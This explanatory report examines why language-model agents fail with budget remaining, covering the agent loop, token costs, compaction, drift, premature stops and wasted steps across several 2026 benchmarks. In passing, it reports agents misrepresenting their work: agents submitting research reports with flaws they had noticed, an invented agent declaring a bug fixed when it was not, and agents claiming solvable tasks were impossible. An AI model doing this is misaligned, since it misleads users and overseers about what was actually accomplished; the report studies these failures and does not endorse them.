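# Context drift and wasted iterations in language-model agents: why runs fail with budget left

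## What are an agent's context, iterations and budget?

A language-model agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and continues until it declares the work finished or something else stops it. People use such agents to fix software, search the web and operate phone apps. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

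Some agents fail because the model lacks the skill for the task. Others fail with time and money left, even though the model could carry out every step, because the agent lost track of what it had found, used its steps on a useless branch, or stopped too soon. Still others fail because the people who set up the run set limits too low for the agent to finish. Telling these cases apart requires being precise about what an agent reads at each step and what resources it uses.

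### The agent loop

The model only turns text into more text. A surrounding program, the scaffold (some authors write "harness"), supplies the tools, carries out the actions, manages the history and enforces the limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's task.
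2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool, for example a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model requested a tool, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request.

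One pass through the loop is an iteration, also called a step or a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic, in the documentation for its agent software, uses it for a single pass, as this report does. In the documentation's four-turn example, the agent runs a project's tests and sees three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports the repair. The full record of a run, from the task to the last action, is its trajectory.

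Codex resends the history because each request to the model is independent of the others. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this resending as a general consequence of letting the model direct the work, because the model needs every earlier tool call, output and piece of reasoning to work out where it is in the task. The model's context is all the text it reads in one request.

### What each call reads

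Resending the history makes the amount of reading grow much faster than the number of turns. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, give the size of the context at turn t as

C(t) = C(0) + Σ [o(j) + r(j)], summed over all turns j before t,

where C(0) is the starting prompt, o(j) is the text that the model wrote at turn j, and r(j) is the tool result that came back. The unit is the token, a word or a piece of one.

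Suppose the starting prompt takes 2,000 tokens and every turn adds another 2,000. The model reads 2,000 tokens on turn 1, 4,000 on turn 2, and 100,000 on turn 50. Over the whole run, it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. Only 100,000 of these are distinct, so the model reads each one about 25 times on average. Doubling the run to 100 turns roughly quadruples the total, to 10.1 million.

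The earlier a tool output arrives, the more input tokens it adds to the run, because each later call includes it again. In a 50-turn run, a 10,000-token error log adds 450,000 input tokens over the 45 later calls if it arrives at turn 5, but 50,000 if it arrives at turn 45.

Providers lower the price through prompt caching. They store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with the same text. Kumar and Pandey put the usual price of a cached token at a tenth of the list price. In the 50-turn example, 100,000 tokens are new and 2.45 million are repeats, so at that rate the input costs as much as 345,000 full-price tokens, about a seventh of the price without caching. Caching does not shorten the context, which still holds 100,000 tokens at turn 50.

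### The context window and the budget

Two limits apply to this process. The context window is the most text a model can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that it covers both input and output. The budget is the most the entire run may use. In the example above, the last call would fit easily into a window of 200,000 tokens, although the run as a whole processes nearly thirteen times that amount.

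The gap can be far wider in practice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave each run between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the test, but kept the running context to about 130,000 tokens using compaction. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the history with a summary so that the run can continue.

Compaction frees space in the context window but doesn't restore any of the budget. If a scaffold condenses a 100,000-token history to 5,000 tokens, the next call is shorter, but the 2.55 million tokens already processed still count against the budget, and writing the summary uses more. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that the cached price applies only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one, so rewriting an early passage also means paying the uncached price for everything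 after it.

The more serious risk is that summarizing loses information. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a summary may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation, and its context-engineering guide says that a detail's importance sometimes becomes clear only later. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which the scaffold inserts into every request.

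*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. It points out that a long task can still fit in a short context if the scaffold summarizes aggressively. A model's time horizon, by contrast, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

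Budgets come in several units. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a guide to the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes these:

| Budget | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Turns | Calls to the model |
| Messages | Every message in the conversation, including tool results |
| Tokens | All tokens read and written, or only those written, or a weighted mix |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by their prices, with separate prices for cached input |
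| Clock time | Everything between start and finish |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting, for instance for an overloaded service |

How long a run can last under a token cap depends on which tokens the cap counts. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the context, 500 of them written by the model. If a cap of 500,000 counts all tokens, including the earlier context resent each turn, the run reaches it at turn 22. If the cap counts only the model's output, 50 turns use 25,000 tokens. Spending caps are also slightly inexact. Anthropic's software receives the cost of a response only after the response arrives, so spending can pass the cap by the price of that response, and by more if helper agents are still running.

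Authors also publish limits in units that are hard to convert, so "the agent ran out of budget" means little without the unit and the amount. McFadyen and colleagues list time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours for tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and caps of 50 to 250 turns for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) gives iteration caps for two agents, 40 for RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands.

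### How a run ends

A run can end in five main ways:

- The agent submits a correct result.
- The agent submits a wrong result and declares the task finished.
- The agent gives up, typically by reporting that it cannot do the task.
- The scaffold stops the run at a cap on iterations, tokens, money or time.
- The context overflows: the next prompt no longer fits into the window, and the model cannot continue.

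An agent's context can overflow very early in a run. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) describes an agent that had five rounds to write several pieces of information to a log file. Its plan was sensible, but one command listed every file on the computer and returned more than 4 million characters. This overflowed the context and ended the run, so more rounds would not have helped.

Some scaffolds have additional rules for ending a run. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, stops an agent that repeats the same action five times in a row. Some runs also end because of software faults or refusals by the model.

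The labels for these endings vary. *AgentBench* (2023), an early test suite, marked a run "completed" whether its result was right or wrong. *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that produces training material for coding agents, separates failed runs that hit a step or cost limit from runs in which the agent submitted a faulty repair. This distinction is easy to lose in a final score. The UK institute's software still grades the output of a run that hits a limit, and according to the guide, the grade is nearly always "incorrect".

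### An invented run of 50 steps

In this invented run, a user asks an agent to fix a web shop that subtracts each customer's discount twice. The cap is 50 iterations, and each adds 2,000 tokens, as in the earlier calculation.

| Steps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | The agent searches the project and opens the right file, pricing.py. Its notes correctly identify the line that subtracts the discount a second time. |
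| 8–9 | It runs the tests. They pass, with a warning about a date format. It looks the warning up and learns that it concerns delivery dates, not prices. |
| 10–26 | It works on the warning anyway. It writes a new plan with a single item, removing the warning, tries three versions of a date library, and runs one command four times with the same output. |
| 27 | It returns to the discount but edits checkout.py, which only displays the total. |
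| 28–30 | It runs the tests again. They pass, because none of them involves a discount. |
| 31 | It declares the fault repaired. The user's own test shows that the shop still subtracts the discount twice. |

Step 31 is a premature stop, meaning the agent ended the run while the task was unfinished and budget remained. An agent can do this by declaring success, as here, or by giving up. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, uses the term only for runs that stop early with a largely correct result and labels other early stops "gave up", so its counts of premature stops exclude some runs that fit the definition here.

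The agent left 19 of its 50 iterations unused. The unused share is even larger when measured in tokens, because later turns process more of them. The 31 turns it used processed 992,000 tokens, 39 percent of what 50 turns would have taken.

Steps 10 to 26 are wasted iterations, which are steps that bring the run no closer to success and produce no information it needs. Repeated commands are the clearest example. *DeLoop* (2026) notes that each one uses tokens and a tool call without producing a new observation. An unsuccessful step is not necessarily wasted. Step 9 repaired nothing, but it showed that the warning was unrelated to the discount, which was a good reason to leave the warning alone. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to waste. *T1* (2026), a project that trains agents for command-line work, cautions that longer runs can reflect useful extra work, repetition that the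 training rewards, or a failure to preserve context.

The new plan at step 10 illustrates goal drift, in which an agent shifts away from the goal the user set. The agent now aims to remove the warning, and its plan no longer mentions the discount. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. Each action may look reasonable on its own, since a careful programmer might also investigate a warning in the test output.

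By step 27 the agent is pursuing the right goal again, but it edits the wrong file even though its correct diagnosis from step 7 is still in the prompt. This is an example of context drift, in which an agent loses track of the current subgoal or the state of the task as the run's history accumulates. The mistake would still count as context drift if compaction had removed the diagnosis, but the remedy would probably be different.

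A capability failure is one that persists when the model has a clean context, the information it needs and ample budget. The invented trajectory does not show whether its failure was of this kind. Step 7 suggests that the model could find the fault, but the model never tried to change the right file, so it is unclear whether it could write a correct repair. Finding out would take further runs under the conditions above.

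### Other meanings of "drift"

Authors use "drift" for several things that share little beyond gradual change. The closest to context drift as defined above is "state drift", which *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) defines as an agent acting on outdated facts even though the current ones are in its context. That definition excludes cases where a summary has deleted the information.

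"Context drift" can also mean a model's gradual departure from the user's intent over a conversation, such as abandoning the requested tone while summarizing text, as in *Drift No More?* (2025). "Semantic drift" has at least two meanings. Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mimosa Framework*, use it for an agent whose aim shifts from finishing the task toward staying consistent with its own earlier output, while *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for stored memories that repeated summarizing distorts. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), "intent drift" means that the user revises the request partway through.

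Even "goal drift" varies a little in meaning between papers. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studies whether agents keep to a goal over long contexts under deliberate pressure to abandon it, which is harsher than a stray warning in a test report. Drift figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term. From here on, context drift means losing track of the subgoal or the state of the task, and goal drift means pursuing a different goal.

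### One failed score, several causes

The invented run scores zero. A run would also score zero if the model could not understand the pricing code, or if the agent used every step well on a larger repair that needed 60 steps but reached the cap at 50. McFadyen and colleagues warn about this last case, because a failure may mean that the model ran out of budget, not that it could not solve the problem.

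The way a run ended narrows the possible causes of failure but doesn't identify which one is right. If the cap in the invented run had been 20 steps, the scaffold would have stopped the agent while it was working on the date warning, and the log would have recorded an exhausted budget. A reader of that log might well conclude that the agent needed more steps, when it had already wasted eleven. An early stop is also ambiguous, since an agent that gives up with half its budget left may have misjudged its progress or may have correctly recognized that the task was beyond its ability.

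Language models choose their output partly at random, so a second run of the same task can take a different path. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. A success on the fourth attempt shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but not why the other three attempts failed. The reason matters because a larger budget helps an agent that was still making progress, while an agent that is stuck on a date warning may just spend the extra budget on that warning.

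## How often do failed runs stop before the budget is spent?

In two benchmarks from 2026, about half of the failed runs ended because the agent stopped, and the rest ended at the limit. In one benchmark, one model stopped on its own in 93 percent of its failed runs and another in only 12 percent, although both completed the same number of tasks. How often agents stop early also depends on task length and on what the scaffold shows them.

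### The overall split

*iOSWorld* consists of 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, whose 26 apps hold the messages, bank records and travel plans of one invented user. Every run had a limit of 50 steps. The failure analysis covers five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model received both a screenshot and a text list of the elements on the screen. Of their 665 runs, 422 failed.

A judge model checked each run against a list of criteria, about eight per task on average, and the share of criteria met became the run's score. Two facts, the number of steps and this score, then decided how to label each failure:

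- "Budget exhausted" means that the agent used all 50 steps (51 percent of failures).
- "Gave up" means that it stopped earlier with a score below 0.67 (26 percent).
- "Premature stop" means that it stopped earlier with a score of 0.67 or more (23 percent).

Together, the two kinds of early stop make up 49 percent of the failures.

The labels suggest why an agent stopped, but the rule can't establish that. An agent counts as having given up whether it announces success after a third of the work or reports that it cannot continue. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 was planning a game day and stopped after 44 steps with a score of 0.65, just below the threshold. The judge's scores differed from human graders' by 0.10 on average, so grading error alone could have changed that run's label.

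*Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) found a similar split in a very different setting. Its benchmark, WorldLeague, has 60 tasks for a simulated robot, such as finding a hidden object or stacking boxes. Eight vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, attempted each task once, with a budget of 10 to 342 decisions depending on the task. A run ended when the model declared the task done or ran out of decisions.

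Of the 480 runs, 439 failed. Of those failures, 238 (54 percent) ended with a mistaken declaration before the budget was spent, and 201 (46 percent) exhausted the budget. Only 41 of the 279 declarations were correct, and no run that reached the limit succeeded.

In 41 runs (coincidentally also the number of successes), the model declared the task done on its last allowed decision. Depending on how many of these runs succeeded, between 197 and 238 failures, or 45 to 54 percent of the total, ended with at least one decision left.

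The declarations were also less reliable than the count of 41 successes suggests. One task was a control whose goal was already met at the start, and all eight models passed it. Without that task, 33 of 271 declarations were correct, about one in eight.

### Differences between models

The 439 failures divide very unevenly among the eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested:

| Model | Tasks completed | Failures by declaration | Failures by exhausted budget | Share by declaration | Median budget used at a failed declaration |
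|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 13 | 23 | 24 | 49% | 87% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 9 | 8 | 43 | 16% | 94% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 8 | 9 | 43 | 17% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 46 | 9 | 84% | 96% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2 | 7 | 51 | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2 | 54 | 4 | 93% | 94% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | 1 | 54 | 5 | 92% | 19% |
| Jev-1.14.0 | 1 | 37 | 22 | 63% | 15% |

Kimi and Qwen each completed two tasks, but Qwen declared itself finished in 54 of its 58 failed runs and Kimi in only 7 of 58. How often a model declares itself finished is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks it can complete.

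The share of the budget used before a model wrongly declared success (last column) matters as much as the split. DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-6.1-Sol had typically used about 95 percent, which leaves around five decisions on a task with 100. Only Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev usually left most of the budget unused, and they had typically used less than a fifth.

An agent can also use nearly all of its budget without working the whole time. About 70 percent of Qwen's decisions contained no valid command, so most of its budget produced no movement.

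Phone agents also differ in how long they persist. When the models in *iOSWorld* saw only screenshots, Gemini 3 Flash passed 28 percent of the tasks and took an average of 21 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 26 percent and took 42. When the models also received a list of screen elements, GPT-5.4 Mini gave up in 47 percent of its failures, compared with about 18 percent for the other four models combined.

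*WorldBench* shows a clearer link between a model's strength and how its runs end on office tasks. Nine models edited spreadsheets, wrote emails and scheduled meetings, with a cap of 30 steps per run. A run counted as a success only if the result was right and every unrelated file was unchanged. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had the highest success rate, reached the cap in 10 percent of its runs, while EuroLLM-9B, which had the lowest, reached it in 58 percent.

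Based on these figures, at least four-fifths of Gemini-3.1-Pro's failures happened before the run reached the cap, since it failed 51 percent of the tasks. EuroLLM-9B failed 89 percent, and fewer than half of those failures happened before the cap.

*WorldBench* also assigns each failed run to one of five categories: wrong output, damage to an unrelated file, reaching the cap, repeated malformed actions, or an execution error. Wrong output is the most common category for the stronger models, while the smallest models most often fail by reaching the cap, which accounts for up to 43 percent of failures (for EuroLLM-9B).

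The 43 percent of EuroLLM-9B's failures categorized as running out of steps understates how often it did so, because each run receives only one category. Those failures make up about 38 of every 100 runs, but 58 of every 100 reached the step cap. The other runs that reached the cap either succeeded or went into another category.

Strong models do not necessarily stop early. On the robot tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra had the second- and third-highest scores, and both reached the limit in more than 80 percent of their failures.

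### Differences between tasks

The phone benchmark has three kinds of task. Single-app tasks stay within one app, while multi-app tasks carry information between two and eight. Memory tasks require the agent to work out a habit from the user's data, such as the most common taxi route. *iOSWorld* gives the following shares, and the numbers of failed runs follow from its pass rates:

| Ending | Single-app | Multi-app | Memory |
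|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 29 | 229 | 164 |
| Budget exhausted | 14% | 55% | 52% |
| Gave up | 38% | 21% | 31% |
| Premature stop | 48% | 24% | 18% |

Early stops account for 86 percent of the failures on single-app tasks, but that figure is based on only 29 runs. They account for a little under half of the failures on the other two kinds of task.

Part of this difference comes from applying the same 50-step limit to tasks of different lengths. The pass rate on single-app tasks stops rising at about step 20, so 50 steps is more than most of them need. On multi-app tasks, it keeps rising until about step 40. On memory tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed 17 percent of them by step 30 and 54 percent by step 50.

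The share of early stops in a benchmark therefore depends partly on how many steps it allows beyond what its tasks need. The abandoned game-day plan ended at step 44, so with a cap of 40 steps it would have counted as an exhausted budget. In *WorldBench*, the reference solutions take 3.3 substantive actions on average and the cap is 30, which leaves plenty of room to stop early.

Research projects have no fixed last step, so the agent has to judge when the work is good enough. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks taken mostly from recent scientific papers. Each agent had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review its own work, which took 92 steps on average. For 70 of the tasks, the environment gave the agent no feedback on whether it was getting closer to an answer.

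A judge agent examined the logs, code and reports of all 800 runs. In 660 of them, it found that the agent had identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the report without fixing it. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting a building's energy use. The agent noticed that the network had barely learned anything and called its main finding "uninterpretable". A one-line change would have retrained the network or added a fairer comparison, but the agent did neither and still opened its abstract with the finding.

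An agent that submits work it knows is flawed has stopped too soon if it could still have fixed it. It is uncertain whether these agents could have, because all runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, and Fei and colleagues do not relate the failures to how much of either remained. They also consider the labels for this group of failures less certain than the others, because human annotators found such judgments harder to agree on.

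### The part played by the scaffold

An agent can also stop because it misunderstands its situation. Fei and colleagues describe a run that lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. Qwen3.7-max wrote down a hypothesis, an alternative and the results that would refute it, then wrote "Ready for your next instruction" and ended its turn. It had written no code, and the run scored zero.

In another run, the same model started forecasting programs in the background, said it would check the results later and asked what to focus on next, although there was no user to answer. The scaffold shut down the unfinished programs, and this run also scored zero.

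Fei and colleagues classify the four-turn run as premature termination, which they trace to shallow reasoning, and the second run as a failure to understand the environment. But in both runs, the model sent a message and waited for a reply, as if it were in a chat. One such message is enough to end the loop, so an automatic reply telling the agent to continue might have kept both runs going.

Such abrupt endings appear to be uncommon. Premature termination, excessive tuning of minor details and persistence with a failed approach together make up only about 3 percent of the failures the judge recorded.

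The information the scaffold gives the agent also matters. Zhou and colleagues repeated a few robot tasks with GPT-6.1-Sol after hiding part of its usual input. With full feedback on each movement, the model placed an object correctly and declared the task done at decision 41. Without the status reports and error explanations, it reached its limit of 52 decisions with no verified placement.

On an object-sorting task, the model declared the task finished at decision 74 when it could see its saved notes, and used all 94 decisions in its budget when it could not. Both runs failed, with three of four placements correct. Each comparison rests on a single run per condition, so chance could explain the differences.

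The interface may also be why Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev stopped so early. These two models picked commands from a fixed set and could repeat a command up to eight times with one decision. The other six set the details of each movement, looked back at earlier images and saved notes. The results can't show whether the models or the interface caused the early stops.

Instructions can also encourage agents to stop early. The prompt in *WorldBench* describes reading a file twice as wasteful and includes the instruction to "prefer acting over inspecting", which could discourage a final check. But in a manual inspection of 400 failures, 19 percent involved needless rereading and 14 percent involved stopping prematurely. The inspectors counted a stop as premature when the agent finished after meeting only the first of several requirements.

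### Would the agents have succeeded by continuing?

An agent that stops with budget left could have tried more, but that doesn't mean trying more would have worked. Testing this directly would require making a stopped agent continue from the same point. Counting how runs ended can't replace that test.

Many of the early stops came before any measurable progress, including 196 of the 238 mistaken declarations on the robot tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tested five models built specifically to control robots, and on 27 of the 59 tasks that all 13 systems attempted, no system earned any credit. Stopping early on such a task may not lower the score. Gemini-Decision-1 scored 5.5 out of 100 with 0.8 million tokens per task, while Qwen scored 6.3 with 6.5 million.

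Extra steps also did little for office agents that had used up their budget. When *WorldBench* raised the cap from 30 to 50 steps, success rates rose by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. EuroLLM-9B went from 10.8 to 11.9 percent, although more than half of its runs had reached the old cap. Agents that stop on their own may differ from agents that hit a cap, but the result suggests that failed runs with steps left would not necessarily have succeeded by using them.

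Other runs ended much closer to the goal. In one phone task from *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 found the fare and arrival time of a ride, then stopped after 8 of its 50 steps without pressing the final "Request" button. It seems very likely that the model could have pressed it. But a high score does not always mean that an agent could have finished the task, since the one criterion it missed may be the hardest.

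In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to train a model that turns plain-language questions into database queries for a company. The model had to be accurate on a standard test, produce few invalid queries on the company's own questions and respond within 15 seconds in at least 90 percent of cases. Only two of the eight main runs met all three requirements.

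Liu and colleagues name underused computing budgets as one of four main bottlenecks. They found that agents coordinated their GPU time poorly across planning, training and testing, and did not systematically compare starting models or training methods. An agent could have used the leftover GPU time to train and test another candidate.

In one failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol missed the response-time limit by about a second. The same model met every requirement when one agent planned the work and another carried it out. It also passed when a single agent did both in OpenAI's Codex instead of OpenCode, the scaffold used in the failed run. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore capable of the task, but the successful runs changed the workflow or the scaffold, so they do not show that the failed run would have passed with more time alone.

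An agent also has to recognize when it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of embodied agents, distinguishes completing a task from knowing that it is complete. Zhou and colleagues found a related gap when they questioned the models after each robot run. In 347 runs, the model answered every question about the scene and events correctly, but it had made no progress on the task in 249 of them. Conversely, GPT-6.1-Sol built a stable tower but then misidentified the most stable stacking order.

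Raising the step limit would not change the result when an agent stops early because it wrongly treats the task as finished. To keep working, the agent would first need evidence that the task may be unfinished, such as a failed test or a problem found by another program.

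## Where do the iterations go in a failed run?

About half of the failed runs in the benchmarks above ended at the limit. An agent can reach it by repeating one useless command, by following a sensible idea that doesn't work, or by working well on a task that needs more steps. Where researchers have examined the steps closely, outright repetition is often a small share of them, and agents use more steps on new, valid actions that don't help. With some weaker models, however, actions that have no effect can take up most of a run.

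### Three ways to measure waste

Run length is a poor measure of waste. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. But agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks produce longer runs whatever the outcome. When the comparison was limited to the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer on 263.

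A better measure needs a standard for what the steps should have achieved, and the strictest is the shortest possible solution. *DetourBench* (2026) makes this computable by building small closed worlds out of records such as software advisories, customs rulings and freight schedules. The agent opens records, which reveal further records, and finishes by committing to a decision. Every access costs one unit, including repeated and invalid ones. Because each world is finite, a program can search it exhaustively and find the exact minimum:

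L = min C(τ), over all action sequences τ that lead from the start to success,

where C(τ) is the number of accesses in the sequence. The same search gives R, the number of accesses still missing when an unfinished run stops. An agent that has made C accesses and is R short of success has therefore made C + R − L accesses that brought it no closer.

The minimum also sets the budget:

B = ⌈1.5 × max(L, L′)⌉

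Here L′ is the length of a route on which the agent sees everything it needs for an informed decision, and the brackets mean rounding up. In all 25 tasks L′ equals L, so a task with a minimum of 12 accesses has a budget of 18.

The weakness of this standard is that its minimum assumes complete knowledge of the world. If an agent opens three similar records to find the right one, two of the accesses count as excess, even if the agent had no way to tell in advance which record was right.

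Outside closed worlds, a human solution can serve as the baseline in place of the minimum number of steps. *RideWay* (2026), a test of agents that book rides, counts the tool calls and turns an agent uses beyond a human reference. In one successful run, the agent asked for the same address three times, even though the user twice told it to "handle it". A human reference shows that a task can be done in a certain number of steps, but a shorter solution may exist.

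Many tasks also have several good solutions, so *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with all valid solution paths. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent has to find by searching. Each tool turns known information, such as an order number, into new information, such as the status of a refund. A call counts as progress if it produces a new value that at least one valid path needs, and every other valid call is a "non-progress call".

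This standard doesn't penalize an agent for taking an unusual route, but it gives no credit for a call that only confirms an earlier value, even if checking was wise. The labels also cover only tool calls, not the agent's searches for tools, so they leave out a large part of some runs.

Most real tasks have neither a computable minimum nor a complete list of solutions, so researchers label the steps after the run. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to mark four kinds of waste: restating known information, fetching the same data twice, padding, and detours, meaning exploration that looked reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. Across runs with six models, about 18 percent of the output tokens were waste, and detours made up most of it for almost every model.

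They tested the labels by deleting restatements and padding from one model's reasoning while it worked:

| Text deleted | Software repairs solved | Tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restatements and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All reasoning | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The model evidently didn't need most of the marked text. However, the test excluded detours because a judge often can't recognize one until later in the run.

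A judge can also rate steps as reasonable in a run that has no chance of succeeding. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents kept retrying installations that could no longer work. They produced substantially more output, but the judge rated many of the retries as reasonable, so the measured share of waste fell.

Percentages from different methods are not comparable. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs of two small Qwen models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and judged 68 percent of all calls removable, including calls that the agent could have merged with a neighboring one. The 18 percent that Zeng and colleagues found is a share of output tokens, not calls.

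### New steps that did not help

In *DetourBench*, five models attempted each of the 25 tasks three times. Of the 375 runs, 99 failed, and 95 of those exhausted the budget. These 95 runs ended a median of three accesses from success, and 47 ended within two. Only 7.6 percent of the accesses in these runs were duplicate or invalid.

An agent with a budget of 18 accesses for a task that needs at least 12 might end three short of the goal, which is close to the average progress in these failures. Nine of its accesses would have brought it closer to the goal, and nine would not. At a rate of 7.6 percent, one or two of the 18 would be duplicates or invalid. The other seven or eight that made no progress would have opened valid records for the first time, but not ones on the shortest route.

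Some of that reading was probably sensible, since the tasks contain similar-looking candidates that an agent may need to compare. *DetourBench* does not separate such checking from avoidable exploration, so we can't count all of the excess as wasted iterations.

The tight budget also explains why nearly every failure ended at the limit. A task that needs at least 12 accesses leaves room for only six more. With a slightly larger budget, some of the 47 runs that ended within two accesses of success might have passed, while others might have kept opening irrelevant records. *DetourBench* did not vary the budget, so its results can't show how many runs would have done each.

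Successful runs made the same kind of unnecessary accesses. On one software-security task that required at least 15 accesses, all 15 runs succeeded, but Claude averaged 17.0 accesses and GLM averaged 21.7. Neither model made any duplicate or invalid accesses, so a program that looks for repeated actions would have found nothing wrong. GLM's extra accesses were to unrelated software packages, rejected repairs and release information. Its average was only 1.3 accesses below the budget of 23, so slightly more exploration would have turned some of these successes into failures.

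How much an agent explores can depend on a single sentence in the prompt. In a separate experiment, *DetourBench* gave four models 40 pairs of problems that differed only in whether a sentence mentioned a certain view of the records. The view was available in both versions. Without the sentence, success fell by 41 percentage points, and agents read 2.9 more irrelevant provisions per run. One model, Qwen3.6-plus, had a 98 percent success rate with the sentence, so it was able to solve most of the problems. Without the sentence, it read irrelevant material and rarely opened the view, and its success rate fell to 42 percent.

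### Wrong branches after a good start

Many failing agents make progress at first. Liu, Lin and colleagues call a failed run "irrecoverable drift" if the agent makes at least one progress call, then a non-progress call, and never makes progress again. In the version of the benchmark where all the needed tools were available, this accounted for 72.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3 percent of Gemini-3.5-Flash's.

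The term sounds stronger than its definition, which describes an agent that did not return to a valid path even though a path to the answer still existed. It also covers very different amounts of waste. An agent that makes six useful calls and one useless call, then gives up, gets the same label as one that makes 50 useless calls.

Across the four models in the analysis, only 3.0 percent of failures were cases of "weak recovery," in which the agent makes progress again after a non-progress call but still fails.

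The figure leaves out every agent that recovered and succeeded, so it does not show that agents rarely recover. Suppose 100 agents each make a useless call. Sixty return to a valid path and solve the task, one returns but fails, and 39 never return. The recovery rate is 61 percent, yet weak recovery accounts for only one of the 40 failures, or 2.5 percent. Measuring recovery would also require counting what happened after useless calls in successful runs.

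Agents sometimes succeed despite wasted steps. *AgentLens* (2026), an analysis of coding agents, reports blind retries in about 43 percent of the 351 passing runs in its comparison. Finding waste in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that the waste caused the failure.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash also had similar drift figures but spent their budgets differently. Both solved about 52 percent of the *PlanBench-XL* tasks, but GPT-5.4 used an average of 23 of the 100 available turns and Gemini used 58. In 77 percent of its failures, GPT-5.4 gave up and responded that it could not provide the answer, although the prompt stated that every task was solvable. Gemini's failures ended in fruitless searching 91 percent of the time, with an average of 29 searches for every tool call. The progress labels don't cover searches, so they capture very little of how Gemini used its budget.

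In failed runs, 78 percent of the non-progress calls came after the agent had already found a tool that could have advanced the task. Most non-progress calls went to recently found tools, while the useful one had often appeared earlier. More searching might not have helped in these cases, because the agent had already found a useful tool and failed to choose it.

Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents that stop would succeed if they continued. They used a harder version of the benchmark, in which faulty or misleading tools replaced some of the useful ones. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the scaffold prompted it to keep exploring, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though the prompt appeared only after wrong answers and so hinted that the answer was wrong.

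On command-line tasks, the decisive error also tends to come early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and settled the final ones. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and was beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

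Zhao and colleagues count steps after the point of no recovery as waste. Their full set of 1,794 runs, including the successful ones, averaged about 35 steps, so a typical failed run may have spent more than half its steps after that point. As with irrecoverable drift, annotators identify this point in hindsight. They observed no recovery after it, but that does not prove recovery was impossible.

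### Fruitless searches and loops

Phones and desktop computers give an agent many places to look. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *DevicesWorld*, tested five agent systems on tasks that combine Android phones, Linux computers and a simulated smart home. Each run had a limit of 50 steps, and the best system completed 12.5 percent of the tasks. Of the failed runs, 41.7 percent exhausted the budget, and Li and colleagues sorted these by the earliest major problem:

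- In 44.6 percent, the agent never obtained the information it needed from the source device.
- In 34.9 percent, it could not complete the action on the target device. It might know what a note should contain, for example, but remain stuck in the dialog for creating the file.
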